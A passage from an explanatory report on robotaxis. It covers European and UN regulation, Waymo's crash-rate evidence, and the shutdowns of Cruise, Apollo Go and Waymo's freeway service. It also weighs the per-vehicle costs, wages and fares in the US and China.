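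Uber and Wayve could open their London service in September 2026, before they had permission for driverless rides, because the person behind the wheel is legally the driver.

The law is probably only part of the reason for starting with safety drivers. Uber also began its Bay Area project with them, although California had been issuing driverless permits for years. Wayve had no established driverless taxi service elsewhere to draw evidence from, so it would have had good reason to start this way even if the full Act had been in force.

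### The road traffic conventions and the UN regulation

Many European traffic laws build on the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has treated that requirement as met while an automated system is driving, provided the system complies with the country's technical and traffic rules. The convention therefore no longer prevents countries from allowing driverless cars, but the amendment applies only within the country whose rules the system meets. Under the amendment, approval for driverless use in Germany does not give a car the right to drive itself in Austria.

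Vehicle standards come from a different branch of the UN system. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first international regulation for fully automated driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The maker has to show this with simulations, track tests and road trials, run an audited safety management system, and keep monitoring its cars after they enter service. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations, partly to accommodate vehicles with no controls for a driver.

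The regulation was not in force in early December 2026. Connected Automated Driving expected entry into force to take about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. CTV News reports that the agreement has 62 parties, so it would take 13 objections to stop the regulation. That is very unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour.

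The regulation's benefits will differ by region. The EU, the United Kingdom and Japan belong to a 1958 agreement to accept each other's approvals, so a maker will be able to use one approval in several markets. The United States and China adopted the same text under a 1998 agreement that doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals. An American company that certifies its own car will still need an approval to sell it in Europe. Siddartha Khastgir (2026), in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, expects the regulation to prevent the fragmented approaches that have made extra work for developers. The regulation can do that for vehicle testing, but city permits and traffic law will still differ by country.

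### Level 3 and Tesla's supervised system

Private cars follow different rules, which for Level 3 are based on *UN Regulation No 157* (2021). The regulation came into force in January 2021 and at first covered cars that kept to their lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h.

Germany approved the Mercedes Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021 and later allowed it speeds of up to 95 km/h. BMW also won approval for a system limited to 60 km/h. Europe had an international Level 3 standard, and cars on sale that met it, well before China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. A lack of rules does not explain the recent retreat by Mercedes and BMW, since the regulation permits higher speeds than either company's system reached.

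Level 2 systems have their own standard, UN Regulation 171. According to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*, the forum adopted it in early 2024 and planned for it to take effect that September. Tesla could release its supervised system to customers in the United States without federal approval, but it needed approval in Europe, and some of the system's functions went beyond Regulation 171.

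Tesla therefore used a provision of EU law for new technology that existing rules do not fit. It lets one country's authority, in this case the Dutch RDW, grant a provisional approval that is valid only in that country. Other countries may then choose to accept it. For the approval to cover the whole EU, at least 55% of member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour, and the Commission must then authorise it. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval must end.

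This is why Tesla's system has spread country by country. Seven EU countries had allowed it by September 2026, according to Auto Bild's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?*. In June, however, the Swedish transport authority had urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to Vimal (2026) in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*. In late November the head of Tesla's factory near Berlin still hoped for EU-wide approval, according to the German news agency dpa in *Automobilindustrie*.

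Unlike the American system, type approval lets a European authority make its support conditional on a software change before the system reaches customers in its country, as the Swedish objection shows. But the same process has also left a Tesla owner in one EU country with a feature that the owner of an identical car across the border cannot use, which a single market is supposed to prevent.

### Prudence or fragmentation?

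*Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (Katanich, 2026) describes European trials as "seven years behind schedule". Officials tend to defend the caution behind the delay. Tzitzikostas stresses that vehicles must be certified against high safety standards before they reach the EU market, and says that large-scale deployment also has to wait for the technology and the market to mature. François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working group on automated vehicles, has said that the car industry handled earlier advances by settling the rules first, according to Highways News. The group's chair, Richard Damm, told AFP that the new UN regulation was "not a compromise on safety" (CTV News). Europe also has fewer road deaths per person than the United States, so it has less to gain from replacing human drivers quickly and more to lose from a bad system.

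Carmakers put more weight on fragmentation. According to electrive, Marcus Bollig, a managing director of the German carmakers' association VDA, said Europe "cannot afford regulatory island solutions" and called for countries to recognise each other's approvals. Barbara Bonte, the MEP whose question Tzitzikostas was answering, asked why the EU lagged behind the United States and Japan. The Commission and national governments accept much of this criticism. Tzitzikostas says the lack of national traffic rules hinders the single market, and according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), talks among member states showed a need for closer coordination.

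Caution justifies testing a car thoroughly once, but not having 27 countries apply different procedures to a car that has already passed. It is still sensible for each country to check how the car handles local roads and traffic, without repeating the whole approval, because a system that works in Munich may not work in Naples.

Fragmentation is also a weak explanation for why Europe's first service took so long. A company needs only one willing country to begin, and Germany, with more than 80 million people, has offered a legal route since 2021. If law were the main obstacle, companies should have started there years ago, but driverless rides came first to Croatia, a much smaller market. For most of that time, Waymo was still building up its service in American cities, and no European company had a driverless taxi ready.

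The differences between countries matter more once a service works and its owner wants to expand. Waymo has opened in city after city in the United States with much the same car, and permissive states such as Arizona and Texas require little more than paperwork. In Europe, each new country can mean another safety review, a different definition of the remote supervisor's job and a different taxi law. That raises the cost of reaching the scale at which a robotaxi company might make money, making Europe less attractive even to a company that could already open in one city.

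The European Commission invited city-led partnerships to propose self-driving passenger services and received 39 responses, according to its *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities*, published on 4 December 2026. Applicants cited differing national procedures as an obstacle and worried about how to pay for the services once the trials end.

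## What the safety evidence shows, and how failures stop a service

Before a driverless service opens, authorities cannot use road tests to establish whether its cars will kill fewer people than human drivers do, because fatal crashes are too rare. Data on injury crashes become useful much sooner, and Waymo's record on them is very good. But good average safety records did not prevent any of the three big shutdowns so far, which began with failures that barely affect a crash rate.

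### How far a fleet must drive to show that it is safe

Suppose a fleet is involved in deaths at a rate of *r* per mile. If the deaths are independent of one another, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To rule out a rate as high as *r* with 95% confidence, the fleet has to drive so far that a death-free record would be a 5% fluke at that rate:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 / *r*, or about 3 / *r*

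In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, for which the formula gives 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. At that pace, it covers RAND's figure of 275 million miles in about 16 months. Its total would have passed that figure in early July and reached roughly 360 million by early December. Apollo Go had driven more than 240 million driverless kilometres (149 million miles) by mid-2026, according to FintecDaily.

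Waymo has still not shown that its cars are less deadly than human drivers, because the calculation of how far they must drive to show it assumes that nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not to blame, but a fair comparison has to count the death because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, since it covers rural highways and motorcycles. Waymo itself says it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths.

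Measuring a death rate precisely takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet as safe as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20%. At its current pace, Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far, and by then it would have replaced its software and cars many times.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be detected sooner. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving fleet has a lower rate, and Waymo drives that far in a week.

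### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its driverless cars and the average human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates. The table covers all driving up to June 2026. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

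| Type of crash | Waymo | Average drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, but the reduction would still be about 90% if Waymo had missed three more.

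Waymo's advantage varies with the kind of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Many of the rear-end crashes were probably human drivers hitting a Waymo that had slowed or stopped, which better software can only partly prevent. The earlier, peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same 96% reduction at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87–99%.

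The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and kept the crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes is almost the same.

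The two analyses differ more in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They measure different outcomes over different periods, but the human benchmark probably contributes to the gap too. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. The benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix, although Waymo's own cars crash at similar rates in the two cities. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, but it makes the reported reduction depend on how well Waymo has modelled human driving.

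### Objections to the comparison

One concern is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. The company answers that its crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, that it publishes the data for others to check, and that its methods have passed peer review. These are good answers, and the IIHS study strengthens them, but outsiders still rely on Waymo for the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

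Critics also point out that the average human driver is a weak standard for comparison, and that many people drive old cars without modern safety features. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from the way people drive now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Its answer about old cars is stronger. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models, and 92% fewer than human drivers overall. But Britain still lacks the comparison with careful and competent drivers that its law calls for.

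Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The true share may vary by city. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%, so the correction cannot account for most of the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

The reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is just as large as the reduction in crashes that injure someone. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so this counts against another objection, that Waymo's cars injure fewer people because they have no driver and sometimes carry nobody at all.

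The exclusion of freeways is more serious. Waymo leaves them out because its cars have driven few miles on them, so its best evidence does not cover the roads where it has had to stop service twice in 2026. The comparison also includes little driving in snow and does not adjust for time of day. It pools years of software versions, so a bad new release would hardly change the average at first.

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, even though a child could have been stepping out from behind one. The company recalled its software in December 2025 and said the fix had reached every car by 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after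 17 November 2025. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so those incidents did not affect its crash rate.

### What is known about Tesla, China and Europe

No other company's driverless crash rate can be compared with Waymo's. American companies must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS says only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate crash rates for either company. Tesla reports its Austin robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, but it withheld the written descriptions of the early ones. Its published figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) come from cars with a person at the wheel to catch mistakes, so they do not show how often the cars would crash without one.

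Chinese companies send their data to the authorities, who do not publish it. In 2024 Baidu said its robotaxis had insurance claims at one-fourteenth the rate of human drivers, but it did not release the underlying figures. The public record otherwise consists of individual incidents. FintecDaily lists several in Zhuzhou, where the mobility company Hello began a robotaxi trial in August 2025. In November one of Hello's cars failed to stop immediately after a collision. In December another car trapped pedestrians underneath it, and the service then closed.

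Self-driving cars have driven too little in Europe for their safety to be measured. Pony.ai's cars in Zagreb had covered about 125,000 miles by the end of October. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would average about half an injury crash over that distance, so having no injury crashes in Zagreb would be almost no evidence of safety.

### Road deaths and the case for haste

The argument for moving quickly is that people keep dying in crashes while regulators wait. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model for weighing small early risks against larger later gains. Imperfect self-driving cars can save lives in the long run if using them makes the technology improve faster. How much a region loses by waiting depends on how dangerous its roads are now.

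| Place | Road deaths per 100,000 people per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.6 | NHTSA estimate for 2024 |
| China | About 4, or about 18 | Recent official counts; World Health Organization estimate for 2016 |
| European Union | 4.5 | European Commission figures for 2024 |
| Great Britain | 2.4 | Government figures for 2024 |

If driverless cars did a tenth of all driving and halved the death rate on those miles, total road deaths would fall by 5%. That would save about 2,000 lives a year in the United States and about 1,000 in the EU, which has over 100 million more people. The expected safety benefit lost to a year's delay is therefore more than twice as large per person in the United States as in the EU. The figure for China depends on which death count is right.

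Where roads are already safer, a self-driving system is also more likely to increase deaths. A fleet with 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles would reduce deaths in the United States, where the rate is about 1.2, but increase them in Britain, where it is about 0.5. At the British rate, a company would need about 600 million miles without a death to show that its fleet was no worse than human drivers, more than twice the RAND figure. These numbers make caution easier to defend in Europe than in the United States, though delaying a safer system would still mean more deaths on a continent where about 20,000 people a year die on the roads.

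### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

The car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. It was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, so it carried out a minimal risk manoeuvre that made the injuries worse.

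California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October because it judged the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown officials video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted the video in some meetings, and that staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it.

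Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service in every city, and in November it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. The DMV set no time limit on the suspension. To get its permits back, Cruise had to satisfy the department that it had met a list of requirements, and it never did. The company returned to some streets in 2024 with people at the wheel, but that December General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis.

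Earlier in 2023, Cruise had reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. A single crash barely changes that figure, but this one ended the service because it exposed a dangerous design error and because officials no longer trusted what the company told them.

### Apollo Go in Wuhan, 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 Apollo Go cars got stuck in the road in Wuhan. One passenger, quoted by FintecDaily, said the screen showed that help would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, so after ten minutes the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. The passenger then got out through an unlocked door. Police said nobody was hurt.

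The police said the preliminary cause was a system failure. An industry insider told the Chinese news site The Paper that a fault had probably triggered the cars' safety checks, which made them stop as designed. Without an account from Baidu, outsiders cannot tell whether the original problem was in the cars, the network or a central server.

Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan the next day, and the city's transport bureau began an investigation. National authorities also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported in late July that permits were available again.

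The closure in Wuhan lasted four months. When cars returned in early August, they served only outlying districts, and riders in one of them, Caidian, could place orders but struggled to get a car. Neither Baidu nor the city published the conditions for reopening. On 18 August Baidu added a notice to its app that the technology was still being tested. The notice lists network failures, power cuts and hacking among the known risks, and Baidu treats placing an order as accepting them.

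### Waymo on the freeways, 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By the following autumn it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which reproduces Waymo's account, lists 13 times that spring when its cars drove into freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then relaxed the limits after making changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

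Waymo stopped freeway rides before any regulator ordered it to. According to SFist (2026), it had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas a day earlier because of extreme weather and cars driving into floodwater.

In June Waymo recalled the software in all 3,871 cars that could drive themselves on freeways. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. Waymo installed it in the whole fleet between 16 and 29 June and started driving on freeways again on 25 June. Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, beginning in Phoenix, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. They had been suspended for about ten weeks. According to Gizmodo, Waymo told TechCrunch that the return would include areas with construction.

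Despite the fix, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* that the DMV barred Waymo from driverless rides and tests on all California freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a DMV statement calling the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the danger to construction workers. Waymo says the recent incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

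The ban has no end date. Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. On 19 November the company filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The recalls cover 4,488 cars, the entire driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The freeway filing cites 11 entries into closed lanes, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still developing the freeway remedy. At the end of November the cars were still staying off freeways.

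California's action against Waymo was much narrower than its 2023 suspension of Cruise, which put Cruise out of business. The state banned Waymo only from freeways, so the company loses longer journeys and airport trips but can keep running the rest of its service.

### Why one fault stops a whole fleet

Driverless cars that run the same software share the same weaknesses. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent, so when one driver misreads a row of cones, nobody takes all the others off the road. In its June recall, Waymo estimated that 100% of the cars covered had the defect, even though most of them had never entered a construction zone. A regulator who has seen one car fail therefore has good reason to expect the same from any other car in the same situation, and no part of the fleet is safer to leave running.

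Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo updated almost 4,000 cars in two weeks, faster than any programme could retrain that many human drivers. But an incomplete repair leaves the same fault in every car, and the incidents with construction zones and school buses suggest that this has happened to Waymo twice.

Losing a connection can have the same effect without any error in the driving software. A car that requests remote assistance and gets no answer stops. That is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but when many cars request help at once, the staff cannot keep up. At Waymo's staffing level in February 2026, if a tenth of the fleet needed help simultaneously, each staff member would have more than four cars waiting. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Waymo said that a surge of requests had created a backlog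 and that its waiting cars had added to the congestion.

A company can limit the damage by sending new software to a few cars first, running separate servers for different cities and making cars able to move out of traffic on their own when remote staff don't respond. These measures cost money and slow down updates, and they don't fix a defect that is already in every car.

### When one operator's fault delays a whole region

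When a company shuts down its driverless taxis, the effect on a city depends on whether other companies are ready to provide service there. Cruise withdrew from San Francisco and Austin in October 2023 after its software failed in California. San Francisco still had driverless taxis because Waymo was also running there. Cruise had run the only public service in Austin, so residents there had none for more than 16 months, until Waymo opened one in March 2025.

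Because Waymo dominates the market, much of the United States is now in Austin's former position. The DMV's order of 11 November applied only in California, but Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) calls the halt a setback to the company's rapid expansion. No other operator is large enough to make up for the lost rides. In practice, California's regulator can influence what a passenger in Phoenix can book, even though Arizona has asked for no change.

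Having three large operators gave China no extra protection during the permit pause, because the authorities treated Baidu's failure as a reason to doubt the whole industry. Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services but had to wait for new permits. Having several operators protects a region only if its regulator is willing to distinguish between them, which requires evidence about each company's cars that the public in China does not have.

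Europe depends heavily on companies whose main fleets are elsewhere. Pony.ai supplies the cars in Zagreb, and WeRide supplies those near Zurich. Apollo Go began tests on London's roads in July, while its Wuhan service was still closed. A serious software fault in Guangzhou could therefore stop a European service the same day, before the local regulator had seen anything go wrong.

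## Costs, wages and fares

A robotaxi saves a driver's pay but adds the cost of sensors, computers, depots and remote staff. The less drivers earn, the cheaper the car has to be for the saving to cover it. This explains much of the difference between American and Chinese fleets, but it does not explain why Europe is behind, because European drivers also earn far more than Chinese ones.

### A simple cost model

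Human-driven taxis and robotaxis both need a basic car, energy and tyres, so only the extra costs matter for the comparison. A robotaxi pays when

extra vehicle and depot cost per km < (*w* / *v*) × (1 − *s*)

Here *w* is the driver's hourly pay, *v* is the average speed over the working day (including time spent waiting), and *s* is the number of remote workers on duty for each car in service. The formula assumes that a remote worker earns as much as a driver.

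At an average speed of 20 km/h, a driver paid $25 an hour costs $1.25 per kilometre, or $375,000 if the car lasts 300,000 km. A robotaxi's other lifetime costs can therefore exceed an ordinary taxi's by up to $375,000 before it becomes the more expensive option, less whatever the operator spends on remote staff. If the driver's wage is $4 an hour, the limit is $60,000.

Estimates of American drivers' pay depend heavily on how pay is defined. *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*, by the earnings-analysis company Gridwise, gives average gross pay of $24.41 per working hour in the second quarter of 2026. The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, reports much lower averages for individual cities, based on data from the Solo app. The model should use pay after car expenses, because a robotaxi company also has to buy and run cars. HR&A Advisors (2025) calculated this for Uber drivers by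 subtracting an estimated cost per mile from gross pay. The lower city figures are therefore safer to use, although they may still include some car costs.

| City | Hourly pay | Source of pay figure | Limit on extra cost, before remote staff | After remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | $18.26 | Solo app | $274,000 | $268,000 |
| Atlanta | $16.43 | Solo app | $246,000 | $241,000 |
| Houston | $15.18 | Solo app | $228,000 | $222,000 |
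| London | $17 | Assumed, close to the British minimum wage | $255,000 | $249,000 |
| Guangzhou | $4 | Assumed | $60,000 | $58,000 |

The speed and lifetime are also assumptions, the same for every city. The last column uses Waymo's staffing of 70 remote workers for 3,000 cars, except in Guangzhou, where it uses Pony.ai's claim of three workers for every 100 cars. The saving grows in slower traffic because the driver takes longer to cover each kilometre. At 15 km/h, every limit would be a third higher.

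London comes out between Denver and Atlanta. On wages alone, it should have been as attractive to robotaxi companies as a large American city.

### What the cars cost

Most public cost figures for American robotaxis are estimates by the bank Morgan Stanley. Molla's *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla* gives several of them. The figure for Baidu's RT6, the main Apollo Go car, is the price of 204,600 yuan that Baidu announced in 2024.

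| Vehicle | Base car | Driving system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar | $75,000 | $120,000–130,000 | About $200,000 |
| Waymo's Ojai | $38,000 | $85,000 | About $125,000 |
| Tesla's current robotaxi | — | — | About $36,000 |
| Tesla's Cybercab (forecast) | — | — | About $25,000 |
| Apollo Go's RT6 | — | — | About $28,000 |

The Ojai's price is uncertain. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* repeats the estimate of $125,000 but also says that Waymo's new driving hardware should cost less than $20,000 per car. Waymo imports the Ojai's body from China, stripped down and valued at $10,000–20,000, so the 100% US tariff on Chinese electric cars adds at most $20,000. Even with the tariff, the parts come to less than $80,000, so either fitting the equipment is very expensive or one of the figures is wrong.

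Whatever it costs, the Ojai van has not yet changed Waymo's finances much. Waymo had only about 300 in service when it opened them to all riders in three cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). The other 3,500 or so cars in its fleet were almost all Jaguars, which cost about $700 million in total to build, based on Morgan Stanley's estimate.

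The parts for the driving system in Pony.ai's seventh-generation car cost 70% less than those in the previous generation, according to 虎嗅网. Pony AI (2025) announced a further 20% cut for cars built in 2026, which would bring the cost down to about a quarter of the previous generation's.

These prices show why Chinese operators needed cheap cars first. The driving system alone costs about twice the Guangzhou limit in a Jaguar, and it exceeds the limit in an Ojai too. A Chinese company that copied Waymo's cars would have lost money on every one, however well they drove. A whole RT6 costs less than half the limit.

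Insurance may already cost less for a robotaxi than for a taxi with a driver. Pony.ai reported in its stock exchange announcement for the third quarter of 2026 that annual premiums for its seventh-generation cars fell by 19% on renewal. They are now about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025.

### Fares against human-driven rides

Waymo charges more than its human competitors, but the gap is shrinking. The price-comparison company Obi surveyed fares in the San Francisco Bay Area from 27 November 2025 to 1 January 2026. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports the averages:

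| Service | Average fare |
|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 |
| Uber | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $15.47 |
| Tesla | $8.17 |

When Waymo entered the market, its rides cost 30–40% more than Uber's or Lyft's, according to Obi. By the end of 2025 they cost 13% more than Uber's. Waymo had lowered its prices since June, while Uber and Lyft had raised theirs. The gap is smaller for people who tip, because Waymo's cars have no driver.

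Tesla's fares are a poor guide to what a robotaxi costs to run. The cars in the survey still had safety drivers, and Tesla would have needed three rides an hour at its average fare to match an American ride-hailing driver's gross pay. Axios thinks Tesla is probably subsidising its rides. If Tesla could keep its fares this low without safety drivers, Waymo would find it hard to recover the cost of its Jaguars.

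In China, robotaxi companies have often undercut human drivers. In Wuhan in 2024, Apollo Go fares started at about 4 yuan (55 cents), compared with about 18 yuan for an ordinary taxi. The Apollo Go fares were heavily discounted, so they are poor evidence of what the rides cost to provide.

### What one car earns

Revenue is a second check on the model. Asplund's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* puts Waymo's annualised revenue at $355 million in February 2026, up from $284 million at the end of 2025. It was then providing just over 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride brought in about $17. That fits Obi's fares, although the revenue estimate may itself be based on ride counts and prices.

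Pony.ai's cars in Guangzhou each took in 299 yuan (about $42) a day in November 2025, according to Briefly's *Is There a Path for Pony AI to Achieve Profitability?*. At 23 rides a day, that is 13 yuan, or less than $2, per ride.

Waymo's fleet was driving four million miles a week in February and earned about $1.06 per kilometre, including kilometres driven without passengers. At that rate, a car would take in roughly $320,000 over 300,000 km. A Pony.ai car would take in about $63,000 over the same distance, assuming it covers 200 km a day.

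A Jaguar's price would take up almost two-thirds of its lifetime revenue, before Waymo paid for charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance or staff. In Guangzhou, the car's total fares would cover less than a third of its price. High American fares could therefore cover the price of an expensive car, but would not leave much for other expenses. The Ojai matters to Waymo because it would leave about $75,000 more per car for those expenses.

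Low fares at home also give Chinese companies a strong reason to go abroad. WeRide already earns most of its robotaxi revenue outside China, and Pony.ai says its European expansion focuses on places with higher fares.

### Empty miles

Operators earn nothing while a car is driving to a pick-up, returning to its depot or driving around waiting for an order. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider on board, up from 41.1% in the second, according to Hubbard. Waymo drove 18% more miles than in the second quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. The average ride was 4.25 miles long and took more than eight miles of driving, including the miles without a rider.

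The filings contain no explanation. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers or been preparing new areas, and that the suspension of freeway driving may have left cars in the wrong places. The first two problems would result from growth and could ease later. The share of Waymo's mileage driven with passengers had earlier risen from 45% to around 58% as the service matured, which gives some reason to expect a recovery.

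The California Air Resources Board estimated that ride-hailing cars with human drivers also covered many miles without a passenger, 38.5% of their total in 2018. If that is still typical, Waymo had to drive about 18% further than human drivers to carry passengers the same distance. This would cut the driver pay saved per kilometre by about 15%, and the limit for a city like Atlanta would fall from $241,000 to about $204,000. A Jaguar could still cost less than that, but the limit for a Guangzhou operator with the same problem would be less than $50,000.

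### Remote staff

Waymo has one remote worker on duty for every 43 cars, so their pay offsets only about 2% of what the company saves on drivers' pay. The share may be lower, because about half of the remote workers are in the Philippines, where wages are much lower, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard points out that the rate per mile did not change as empty driving increased. Each extra empty mile therefore adds to the remote team's work as well as the electricity bill.

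In China, permit rules can matter more to costs than technology does. Shanghai requires one remote safety officer for every car unless it relaxes the rule, and an operator under that requirement saves no wages. With one officer for every three cars, the Guangzhou limit falls from $60,000 to $40,000.

Pony.ai's chief technology officer, Lou Tiancheng, says that daily operations need only three people per 100 cars. 虎嗅网 notes that the company has not fully explained whether this includes remote assistance, engineering support or head-office staff. The figure must exclude remote safety officers, unless cities have exempted Pony.ai from the national minimum of one officer for every three cars.

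### Pony.ai's break-even claim

Unit economics are the revenue and running cost of one vehicle, excluding research and head-office costs. Pony.ai announced in November 2025 that its seventh-generation cars had broken even on this measure across Guangzhou. It made the same claim for Shenzhen in February 2026, when each car there took in 338 yuan a day.

The Guangzhou claim rests on daily averages from two weeks, soon after the new cars entered commercial service. Pony AI said the launch had nearly doubled new registrations within a week, so some of those rides may have come from curious first-time customers. The later result in Shenzhen makes the claim more credible, but both come from the company, and neither includes full accounts for one car.

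According to 虎嗅网, the measure covers depreciation of the car and its driving system, charging, maintenance, insurance, remote assistance and ground staff. It excludes research, head-office costs, and expansion into new cities and abroad.

Those costs are much larger than anything the cars earn. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony.ai had:

- revenue of $44.6 million, of which robotaxis brought in $17.8 million and self-driving trucks slightly more;
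- gross profit of $7.9 million;
- operating expenses of $76.6 million, including $60.1 million for research and development;
- an operating loss of $68.7 million, compared with $69.7 million a year earlier.

Pony.ai's net loss more than doubled to $136.3 million, but this exaggerates the deterioration. 凤凰网 reports that $77 million of it was a paper loss on securities the company holds. Pony.ai's American shares closed at $3.70 on the day of the results, down from $14.50 at the end of 2025.

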